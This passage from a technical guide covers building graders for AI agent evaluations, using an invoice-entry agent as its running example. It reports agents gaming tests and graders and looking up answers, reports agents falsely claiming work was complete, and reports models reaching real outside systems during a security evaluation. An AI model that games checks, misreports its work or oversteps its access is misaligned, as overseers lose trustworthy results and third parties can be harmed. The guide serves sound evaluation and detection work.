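The invoice company should label a service outage or an expired password separately from a mistake by the agent, then rerun the affected pair. Running out of memory is harder to classify. If another program used up the memory, the company should rerun the trial. If the agent opened 400 scans at once and would also do so at a customer's office, the failure should count against the agent. The company should write this rule before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to excuse more failures in the version it prefers.

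### What to record

The environment disappears when the coordinator resets it, so anything the grader or analyser will need must be saved first. The first five records in this table come from the early 2026 design of skill-creator, as copied at skills.sh, and the sixth is a useful addition.

| Record | Contents | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `transcript.md` | The log of the run | The agent used a file left by another trial |
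| Output files | The finished work | The agent reported five invoices but entered four |
| `metrics.json` | Tool calls, steps, errors and output size | The new version needs twice as many steps |
| `timing.json` | Time taken (and tokens, in the September copy) | A higher pass rate comes at a much higher cost |
| `user_notes.md` | The agent's doubts and workarounds | A correct total was a guess |
| Setup record | Model and tool versions, resource limits, network access, machine and start time | The two versions ran under different conditions |

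Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token. In the September design, the token count and duration arrive in a message when a sub-agent finishes. The system does not store them anywhere else, so the coordinator has to save them at once. If it misses some of these messages, the average cost will cover only part of the trials.

Time is less reliable than token count for comparing versions, because it includes any wait for a busy service. Time still matters to customers, so a team should record both.

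The agent's notes about its doubts are easy to collect and can expose a weakness that no assertion covers, such as a total that the agent guessed correctly. In the early design, the coordinator reads these notes even when every assertion passes. The September prompt no longer includes an instruction to write them, though adding one line would restore them. An empty notes file is weak evidence that the run went well, since an agent can fail to notice a problem or falsely report success.

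### Passing without doing the work

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work it is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this evaluation cheating and divide it into two kinds: solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Both terms apply whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

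CAISI searched its past evaluation logs with a model-based tool, and people checked each case of successful cheating it found. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained successful grader gaming. This figure is higher partly because a few tasks were faulty and several models found the same loopholes in them. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

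Those logs came from models of 2025 and earlier. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, reported a far larger effect on SWE-Bench Pro. Its auditing agent judged that Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

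Opus's score fell by much less than 63% of its successes, which suggests it could solve many of those problems without looking up the answer. Some of the fall may also have come from the restricted network blocking documentation that a programmer would normally read, rather than from losing access to answers. The comparison still shows how much a score can depend on what the agent can access.

How evaluators treat suspect trials can matter even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

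| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Its standard method counts the attempts as failures, which is also a good default for a product team, because a customer who needed the work has not received it. However, this may underrate an agent that could have succeeded honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. If the instructions left unclear whether a method was allowed, a team should correct the task and rerun both versions.

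Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When the institute asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they did not consistently admit the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

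The institute uses a model to scan each transcript and also reviews transcripts manually. Such reviews can also catch ordinary faults in tools and tasks, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Before the trials, a team can remove stray answers, state which methods are allowed, and restrict network access to what the task requires.

It should then test the network restriction from inside the environment, because telling an agent that it has no internet access does not close the connection. In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic told Claude models under test that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open and the models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring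 the logs live would have helped reveal the fault sooner. In its September assessment, the company also found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

### Repeated trials

Even a well-isolated agent gives different results on different attempts, so each task needs several trials. Skill-creator's September instructions call for only one trial per version, which is too few to distinguish a task the agent always passes from one it passes half the time.

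Two measures summarise repeated trials. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^k = *p*^*k*

If an agent has a 75% success rate, the chance that it fails all three of three trials is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. Its pass@3, the chance of at least one success, is therefore about 98%. Its pass^3, the chance that all three trials succeed, is only about 42%, so how good the agent looks can depend heavily on which number its developers publish.

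Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users need consistent behaviour. A programmer who asks for three versions of a function and can test them all benefits from a high pass@3. The invoice company should use pass^k, because its clerks expect every batch to be right and one correct spreadsheet out of three is little use to a clerk who can't tell which it is.

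Both measures should be calculated for each task and then averaged. Two agents with the same overall success rate can otherwise look alike when they behave very differently:

| Agent | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Always succeeds on three-quarters of tasks and always fails on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Retrying will help only the first agent. The second may be the better one to deploy, because the company can learn which invoices that agent cannot handle and give those to a person.

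Cubing an agent's observed pass rate to estimate pass^3 gives too high a figure on average when there are few trials. If an agent passes a task in 6 of 8 trials, cubing 75% gives 42%. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of three trials that contain only successes. Here, that is 20 of 56 groups, or 36%. The estimate for pass@3 is the share of groups with at least one success. With only two failures, every group of three has one, so the estimate is 100%, although three more trials could all fail.

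The formulas based on *p* also assume that the trials are independent. If an overloaded machine makes all three trials of a task fail together, a retry on that machine helps less than the formula implies, so the formula overestimates pass@3. It also underestimates pass^3, because successes cluster too.

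## Choosing what evidence the grader sees

A grader can catch a fault only if the material it receives shows some trace of the fault. When a trial ends, the coordinator has the agent's closing message, the transcript and the output files, and it may also have kept the environment running. If the coordinator doesn't pass on the evidence of a fault, a better model or a stricter rubric cannot make up for the omission.

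### Four levels of evidence

| Evidence | Faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The final reply | An unclear or incomplete answer, the wrong tone, figures that contradict the request | Anything the agent did, or failed to do, without mentioning it |
| The full transcript | A skipped check, a forbidden action, a claim that no tool result supports | Effects that no tool result displayed, such as a save that failed silently |
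| The output files or database state | Wrong totals, missing rows, changes to records the agent should have left alone | A skipped check that happened not to change the result, a false statement to the user |
| Live access to the environment, with tools | Faults that appear only when someone runs or queries the result, such as a formula that breaks when a clerk adds a row | Steps that left no trace in the environment, and anything the grader does not think to look for |

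Suppose the invoice company requires its agent to search the payments ledger for each invoice number before entering it, so that nobody pays an invoice twice. In one trial the agent searches, finds no earlier payment and adds the row. In another it skips the search and adds the same row. The invoice happens to be new, so both spreadsheets are correct. Both trials end with the message "I added invoice 1187 for 1,250.00".

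A grader that reads only the request and this message gets the same input in both trials, so any difference between its verdicts comes from randomness in the grader. If it gives both trials the same verdict, it either passes the run that broke the rule or fails the run that followed it. Comparing the spreadsheets does not help either, because the two runs differ only in their transcripts.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, makes this argument with the example of an agent that refunds the right amount without checking eligibility, and confirms it by planting such faults in correct runs. Mohammadi also shows that a grader can have the evidence and still not use it. One judge received every step of a run, with instructions to check each one. The agent's reply ended by falsely claiming to have cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge went through all six steps,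 found them correct and passed the run. A separate check that every claim in the reply has a matching tool result might catch this, though Mohammadi did not test one.

### When the agent wrongly reports success

The final reply is the agent's own account of its work, and it is often wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run a *false success* when the agent claims to have finished but the environment shows that it has not.

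Advani analysed 9,876 runs on τ2-bench by eight model families. The agents failed 1,730 times, and 616 of those failures (36%, or about 6% of all runs) were false successes. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They made up just under half of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. That independent check may discourage false claims, but a single set of tasks cannot rule out other explanations.

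Model judges struggled to detect false successes even when they saw the whole transcript. Advani asked five judge models, under several prompts, whether each task was complete, and scored them on the chance that they would find a random false success more suspect than a random real success. Guessing would score 50%, and no combination of model and prompt exceeded 65%. The judges treated confident wording as evidence of completion, and the best judge's score rose from 58% to 64% when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

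A simple classifier that uses word frequencies scored 83% on tasks it had not seen. A person reviewing 10% of the runs would find 72% of the false successes if the classifier chose which runs to review, and 13% if the best judge did. But half of the runs the classifier flagged at that review rate were false alarms, and its score fell to about 67% when it moved between airline and retail tasks. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. A team that can query the database should still do so, because the query directly checks what the judges had to infer from the text.

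Newer agents also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing folders of files small enough to fit in each model's context window. A program counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In those runs, 52.8% of the replies claimed a full review and another 27.5% did not mention that the review was incomplete.

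Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Requiring agents to delegate to sub-agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. A coordinator should therefore not treat a sub-agent's report of completion as proof.

In this experiment, a program first worked out from the transcript which files the agent had touched. A model judge then received that list, along with the agent's reply and report, so it never had to search a long transcript. It decided only what the agent had claimed about its coverage. The invoice company could easily copy this method by having a program list the PDFs that the agent opened, then having the grader compare the list with the statement "I checked all five invoices".

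### When the result is right but the procedure was broken

Checking the database catches false claims about the result, but it can pass a run in which the agent broke the rules along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call such a run a *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion*. It differs from the runs that pass τ-bench by doing nothing, because the agent did the work.

In one study, GPT-5 compared transcripts of three models on τ-bench with the company's policy. It checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Among the runs that τ-bench scored as successes, at least one of these six checks failed in about 27% of GPT-5's and up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. Many of the faults were in what the agent told the customer, such as an invented price,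 which the final database does not contain.

The extra evidence also changed the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking 68% to 61% when the grader checked only the database. Once Cao and colleagues excluded corrupt successes, Kimi led 27% to 16%.

Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. The judge therefore produced few false positives, but reading only flagged runs cannot reveal how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and the agent flagged least often, so some of its lead may come from grading its own runs more leniently.

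Other benchmarks find the same problem at very different rates:

- In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome (28%) broke a procedural rule.
- In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ2-bench score (83%) contained a violation, such as a missing confirmation.
- In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), 151 of 164 runs that passed every final-state check (92%) failed a check on the transcript.

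These rates depend heavily on how many rules the evaluators wrote and how minor a breach they counted. The enterprise study leaves each field to judge how severe the violations are. The BABA-Bench figure is the lowest but probably the most worrying, because 82% of the permission incidents it recorded involved a patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases but broke a rule in 36% of them. Across all models, the share of completed runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in easy settings to 45% in hard ones.

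A state check can cover part of a procedure if each step leaves a record. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with an expected one in 507 business cases, without prescribing the agent's steps. This comparison can still reject a wrong approval path or a ticket that the agent closed too early, because both appear in the records. In 30 cases the benchmark adds a rubric for the reply, for example to check that the agent did not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. If the invoice company's ledger logged every search, a program could detect a skipped search without reading the transcript.

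### Judges that gather their own evidence

The graders described so far use whatever evidence the coordinator gives them, whereas an agentic judge looks for evidence itself. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested their agentic judge on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI programming tasks with 365 requirements. One task requires images of a certain resolution in a certain folder, which a judge can confirm by opening the folder.

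Three experts spent about 58 hours grading the work of three coding agents, then another 28.5 hours agreeing on a final verdict for each requirement. Before conferring, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts. The figures given earlier, 90% for the agentic judge and 70% for a plain model judge, measure agreement with the final verdicts. The agentic judge took about 98% less time and money than the experts.

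Agreement makes a judge look better than it is here because the coding agents failed so often. The two best met about 29% of the requirements, counting a requirement as unmet if its prerequisites were unmet. By that count, a judge that rejected everything would have matched the experts about 71% of the time, roughly as often as the plain judge, which matched them 70% of the time.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the benchmark replays the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final environment, then lets the judge inspect it with tools. For the web research tasks, the judge uses tools to look up sources on the web.

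The main score is F1, which combines the share of passed attempts that are good with the share of good attempts that the judge passes. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 64.5 to 77.3. Shi and colleagues conclude that weaker models with tools beat the strongest judges without them. This holds for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5 mini, which scored below Gemini 3 Pro without tools (75.1). Tools can also make a judge worse. On file tasks, they lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 69.8 to 62.7.

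For a development team, the error rates matter more than F1. The table gives the rates for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Type of task | False passes without tools | False passes with tools | False fails without tools | False fails with tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In-depth web research | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
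| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

On file tasks, the judge's whole improvement with tools came from rejecting fewer good attempts, and it still passed about half of the bad ones. On web research, it passed more bad answers with tools than without. The effect also depends on the model, as GPT-5 mini's false passes on spreadsheets fell from 37% to 9% with tools. A team should therefore measure both false passes and false rejections on its own tasks before assuming that tools make a judge reliable.

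In most of DeepSeek's errors, the judge called the right tools but then misread the output or reasoned badly from correct evidence. In one case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs, considered the strict reading of the task and then accepted the lenient one. A clearer assertion would have helped. In another case, the judge correctly concluded that a required file did not exist, but the system recorded a pass. The software that extracts verdicts may have caused this error, so a team should compare a sample of recorded verdicts with the judge's reasoning.

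In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) found that two separate judges, one with the transcript and one with access to the environment, did better than a single judge with both. The judges looked for harm, such as stolen data or destructive edits, rather than failure at a task. The environment judge had read-only tools and no transcript. All three judges used the same model and definition of harm.

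Of the 127 harmful runs on which both single-source judges gave verdicts, 66 were caught by both, 33 by the environment judge alone, 10 by the transcript judge alone and 18 by neither. Flagging a run whenever either judge objected would catch 86%, compared with 78% for the environment judge and 60% for the transcript judge. The judge with both sources missed more harm than the environment judge. On one benchmark it made only 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with the environment judge's 24.1, perhaps because the transcript seemed to make further checks unnecessary.

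If a team fails a trial whenever either judge flags it, the team will reject more good work than if it used only one judge, because both judges' false alarms count. On the benchmark where people had labelled harmless runs, the environment judge wrongly flagged 14 of the 86 harmless runs and the transcript judge wrongly flagged 6.

Inspection also costs money. The environment judge cost about $0.51 per run with GPT-4.1 and $0.04 with a DeepSeek model, so grading the invoice company's 300 trials would cost about $152 or $11. In their survey, You and colleagues list cost as an open problem for agentic judges, along with reliability, safety and governance. They count a judge as agentic only if it gathers evidence or makes a specific check and then uses the result in its verdict, so having several role names or voting several times is not enough. Skill-creator's grader qualifies because it opens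 the output files and verifies claims itself.

A judge with tools can also damage the evidence it is inspecting, for example by saving a spreadsheet it only needed to read. Giving the judge read-only tools or a separate copy of the environment prevents this. A copy can be rebuilt by replaying the agent's actions only if those actions always lead to the same state, so Shi and colleagues dropped office tasks with unstable interfaces. *WeaveBench* (2026) also runs its judge in a new process for every case to give it a clean start.

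### Grading the path or the product

A grader that can read the transcript could grade the agent's steps as well as its output. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls and advises grading what the agent produced. If the invoice test required the agent to open the PDFs one at a time, it would fail an agent that correctly extracted all five with a single script.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for grading progress step by step. They say that a final-state check gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first stage and to one that fails at the ninth, doesn't show where the agent went wrong, and may reward an agent that reached the right state by cheating. Their benchmark divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and people labelled the steps of recorded attempts at these tasks.

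Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, which grades step by step, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, an earlier benchmark that checks only the final result. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are also longer and use more applications, so the difference does not measure the effect of step-by-step grading. That grading did show that Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but also took more than 50 steps that served none of them, which a check of the final result would miss.

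Model judges can do some of this grading well. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second human. It was much weaker at judging whether a single step made progress, with an F1 score of 74.7 against 94.1 for the human. Completed subgoals are therefore a safer basis for a score than the usefulness of each step. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250 with this model and $15 with the smallest GPT-5.6 model, which judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly.

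The two positions overlap. Anthropic objects to fixed sequences of actions, whereas OSWorld-Pro mostly grades milestones and includes only tasks in which each milestone depends on those before it. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, for example for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund. Its sample test for a refund agent even requires calls to the tools that verify identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. Anthropic's objection still applies to OSWorld-Pro in one respect, because OSWorld-Pro assigns an application to each subgoal, so an agent that gets the same result another way could lose credit.

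Grading the product suits tasks that have many acceptable methods and a result the grader can inspect fully, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. The grader must check the path when the steps protect someone or when an agent could reach a correct answer by luck. *CXBench* (2026), which covers regulated customer service, therefore gives separate verdicts on the product and the path. In a banking task, one grader checks that the agent filed the right dispute and another checks that it first made the required disclosures. Long tasks also benefit from grading at milestones, because few agents may reach the end.

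Path criteria can require or forbid specific actions without fixing the order of every step. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests reviews of medical records, lists what the agent must and must not do, but otherwise lets it investigate in any order. For example, the agent must not treat the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. For the invoice agent, "search the ledger before adding each row" and "do not edit last month's rows" would be enough.

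*AGIBenchmark* (2026) offers a simple way to keep the results apart. Each run receives a 1 or a 0 for reaching the goal (*G*), following the rules (*P*) and having enough evidence for its result (*E*). The joint score is *J* = *G* × *P* × *E*, so the gap between reaching the goal and full success splits into two parts:

*G* − *J* = *G*(1 − *P*) + *GP*(1 − *E*)

The first part counts correct results that broke a rule, and the second counts correct results that followed the rules but lacked evidence. Suppose 80 of 100 invoice trials produce a correct spreadsheet. In 12 of those 80, the agent skipped the ledger search, and in 5 others it reported a check that no tool result supports. The spreadsheet score is then 80% and the joint score is 63%. The company can try to fix the 12 by making its software require the search, and the 5 by having the agent attach the search results to its reply.

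## Grading an output criterion by criterion

Skill-creator's grader uses the transcript and output files to pass or fail each assertion separately, instead of judging the run as a whole. A developer can then see which requirements the agent missed and compare each verdict with its evidence.

### The grader's procedure

In GitCode's copy of the instructions, the grader handles each run as follows:

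1. It reads the whole transcript and notes the task, the steps, the final result and any errors.
2. It opens each output file that bears on an assertion. For a file that isn't plain text, such as a spreadsheet, it must use inspection tools and not rely on what the transcript says the file contains.
3. It looks for evidence on each assertion, gives a verdict, and quotes or describes what it found.
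4. It extracts claims that the agent made and checks them, even if no assertion covers them.
5. It reads the executor's notes for doubts and workarounds.
6. It criticises the assertions where it sees a clear gap, then writes its results to `grading.json`.

An assertion passes only if the grader can cite specific evidence that it is true and that the agent really did the work. It fails if the evidence is missing, contradictory or superficial, or if the output seems to be right by coincidence. Suppose the invoice agent can't read a total, guesses 1,250.00 and happens to be right. The grader should fail the assertion about totals, although a program that compared the spreadsheet with the correct figures would pass it.

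The instructions divide the agent's claims into three types. The grader can check a factual claim ("I added five invoices") against the files and a process claim ("I used the scanning script") against the transcript. For a quality claim ("all fields are correct"), the grader has to decide whether the evidence justifies the claim.

These checks target agents that describe actions they never carried out. In one airline task, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading but never made the change. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge with criteria such as "request fulfilment" caught this. On 62 τ-bench runs, that judge wrongly passed 6 of the 52 failed runs, compared with 9 for a judge using the G-Eval method. But both judges rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs, so neither would be much use to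 a development team.

Text inside an output can sway a model grader, so the grader must treat everything the agent wrote as data and never follow instructions in it.

### A record of one trial

This shortened record covers one trial with five invoices.

```json
{
  "expectations": [
    {
      "text": "There is one row per invoice, and each total equals the total on its invoice",
      "passed": false,
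      "evidence": "Invoice 1187 shows a total of 1,250.00, but cell E12 contains 1,000.00"
    },
    {
      "text": "The agent searched the ledger for each invoice number before adding its row",
      "passed": true,
      "evidence": "Transcript steps 4, 9, 14, 19 and 24 show a search, each followed by the new row"
    },
    {
      "text": "Last month's rows are unchanged",
      "passed": true,
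      "evidence": "Rows 2 to 11 match the spreadsheet supplied with the task"
    }
  ],
  "summary": {"passed": 2, "failed": 1, "total": 3, "pass_rate": 0.67},
  "claims": [
    {
      "claim": "I checked the supplier's tax number on every invoice",
      "type": "process",
      "verified": false,
      "evidence": "The transcript shows this check for invoice 1187 only"
    }
  ]
}
```

The field names `text`, `passed` and `evidence` have to be exact because skill-creator's results viewer depends on them. The false claim about tax numbers appears in the record but doesn't lower the pass rate, so a run could score 100% even if its output gives a clerk false information. A team that sees the same false claim several times should write an assertion for it.

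When a grader cites its evidence, such as cell E12 of a spreadsheet, a person can check the verdict in seconds, but the citation doesn't prove that the verdict depended on that evidence. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) tested this on 218 criteria that a model judge had marked as met, replacing the decisive evidence with a plausible wrong value. The judge changed 73.5% of its verdicts to "no" and a few more to "not enough evidence", but left about 22% at "yes".

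### When a script should replace the model

Checking whether cell E12 contains 1,250.00 takes no judgement. Public Agent Wiki's copy of skill-creator instructs the coordinator to write and run a script for any assertion that a program can check, because scripts are faster, more reliable and reusable in later rounds.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts and a model judge with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checks, where agreement was 97.3% for the scripts and 92.2% for the judge. But a task passes only if all its checks pass, so one wrong check can reverse the result.

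The model judge worked from screenshots and the agent's log. Two words typed into one spreadsheet cell look almost the same in a screenshot as two words in neighbouring cells, whereas a script reads the cells directly. Some of the gap therefore comes from the evidence the model was given, and a model that could open the file might do better. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with a criterion that no script could check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right two boxes, so the comparison covers only tasks that scripts can grade.

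Scripts have bugs too. Before repairs, these scripts agreed with people on only 85.2% of the comparison tasks, not far above the model judge's 79%. To find the bugs, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the scripts' grades with a model's. The grades differed on 159 tasks, and the script was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic repair loop fixed 68 of the 76. The invoice company could do the same on a small scale by having a script and a model grade the same 30 runs and investigating every disagreement.

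### How accurate model graders are

Some assertions, such as "the note explains why the total is missing", need a reader to judge them. The most direct evidence on how well models grade single criteria comes from RuVerBench, which Peng, Qi and colleagues present in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026). It contains 2,458 cases drawn from four existing benchmarks, each with an agent's output, one criterion, and a human label that records whether the output meets the criterion.

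The researchers first removed criteria that depended on taste, needed outside information or combined several independent conditions. A hired team, which had scored above 90% in a trial round, and an internal group then labelled every case independently. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of cases. The researchers re-examined each disagreement before settling the final label. The annotation took about 500 hours.

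RuVerBench scores graders by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a grader that passes everything scores only 50, regardless of how many outputs are good. The benchmark calculates balanced accuracy for each category of criterion, then averages the results.

| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
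| Share of criteria met | 39% | 83% |
| Best model's balanced accuracy | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model in each field scores close to the human annotators. The human reference is the average of the two annotator groups' scores against the final labels, and it is probably too high because the same two groups produced those labels. On coding transcripts, the hired team scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2, and GPT-5.4 scored between them.

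Grading one kind of work well doesn't guarantee that a model will grade another well. GPT-5.4 came only fifth on research reports, with 91.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 at judging whether a coding agent did what the user asked, but 72.1 at judging whether it used its tools correctly. Newer models may do better, but Peng and colleagues had already discarded vague criteria, so a team's own assertions will often be harder to grade.

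The errors fell into two main types. In *partial satisfaction*, the model accepts incomplete evidence, which produces a false pass. For example, one criterion required a table row to give a study's title, F-test and industry diversification, but the model passed a row that gave the market, period and main conclusion. In *requirement expansion*, the model adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain, which produces a false fail. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a suitable software filter because the answer didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard.

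A grader model can also apply its own idea of good behaviour instead of the criterion. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a run in which the agent wrote in English, because the user had written in English. Splitting a criterion with three required items into three assertions would probably prevent some false passes, since the grader would have to find evidence for each. Stating what is optional should reduce false fails.

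The grading errors of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16.1% on average in research reports and 20.6% in coding transcripts. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, Claude was stricter, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted near matches. This low overlap is the main argument for panels of different models. It also means that a company should use the same grader to test the old and new instructions, because a different grader could change the pass rate even if the agent's work stayed the same. If the company changes the grader, it should regrade the old runs.

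### One criterion per call, or several

Peng and colleagues also tested three common design choices with six models on a fifth of the cases. This subset includes about 170 coding cases, of which probably only about 30 have an unmet criterion, so a few verdicts can change a score by several points. The large effects are therefore more reliable than the small ones.

Asking about several criteria in one call uses fewer tokens, because the model reads the transcript only once. On research reports, four criteria per call changed each model's score by less than two points, although some models lost five or six points with three per call. The losses were much larger on coding transcripts, where with four criteria per call Kimi K2.6 lost 31 points, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 26 and GLM-5.1 lost 23. Peng and colleagues attribute these losses to evidence scattered across a long transcript. Some of the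 loss may come from formatting errors, because the team replaced any answer their software could not parse with a random verdict.

Skill-creator's grader receives all of a run's assertions at once. It can return to the files for each one, so it may lose less accuracy than a model that grades them all in a single reply. Anthropic's own guide recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, uses a single judge agent, which is cheaper. The agent inspects the result and then grades one criterion per turn.

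If the invoice company had six assertions that needed a model, grading each one separately would take 1,800 calls for its 300 trials instead of 300. Moving most assertions into scripts keeps that affordable. For short outputs, such as a five-line note, grading the criteria together is a reasonable way to save money.

### Strict or flexible wording, and repeated votes

The wording test compared a default prompt with a flexible one, which told the model to accept equivalent wording, and a strict one, which told it to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. In the voting test, the model graded each case several times and the majority verdict was used. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy on coding transcripts, with the models in order of their original scores.

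| Grader | Flexible wording | Strict wording | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.1 | −1.0 | +3.3 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −5.6 | +8.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.2 | +11.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 |

Strict wording helped the two weakest models a great deal and hurt the three strongest. Skill-creator's burden of proof resembles the strict prompt, so it may lead a capable grader to fail outputs that should pass. Peng and colleagues did not try the variants on GPT-5.4, Gemini or Claude, so a team using one of these should test both wordings on runs it has labelled itself. Putting the exact requirement in the assertion is a safer way to be strict, because the strictness then applies only to that requirement.

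Repeated votes helped most models slightly, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. To see why the benefit runs out, let *p* be the chance that a single vote on a given criterion is correct. If the votes are independent given *p*, the chance that a majority of three is correct is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When *p*, the chance that a single vote is right, is 80%, a majority of three votes is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. When *p* is 20%, those figures fall to 10.4% and 5.8%. Voting therefore reduces random errors but makes a consistent mistake more certain. If the grader treats "total" as the amount before tax, running it again will usually return the same wrong verdict.

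GPT-OSS-120B showed both effects on coding transcripts. It was usually right on about 80% of the criteria, and voting brought its accuracy on those close to 100%. It was usually wrong on the remaining 20%, where its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero was inevitable because the same nine votes determined which criteria went into that group. Its balanced accuracy rose by 0.6 points with three votes and fell by 3.6 with nine.

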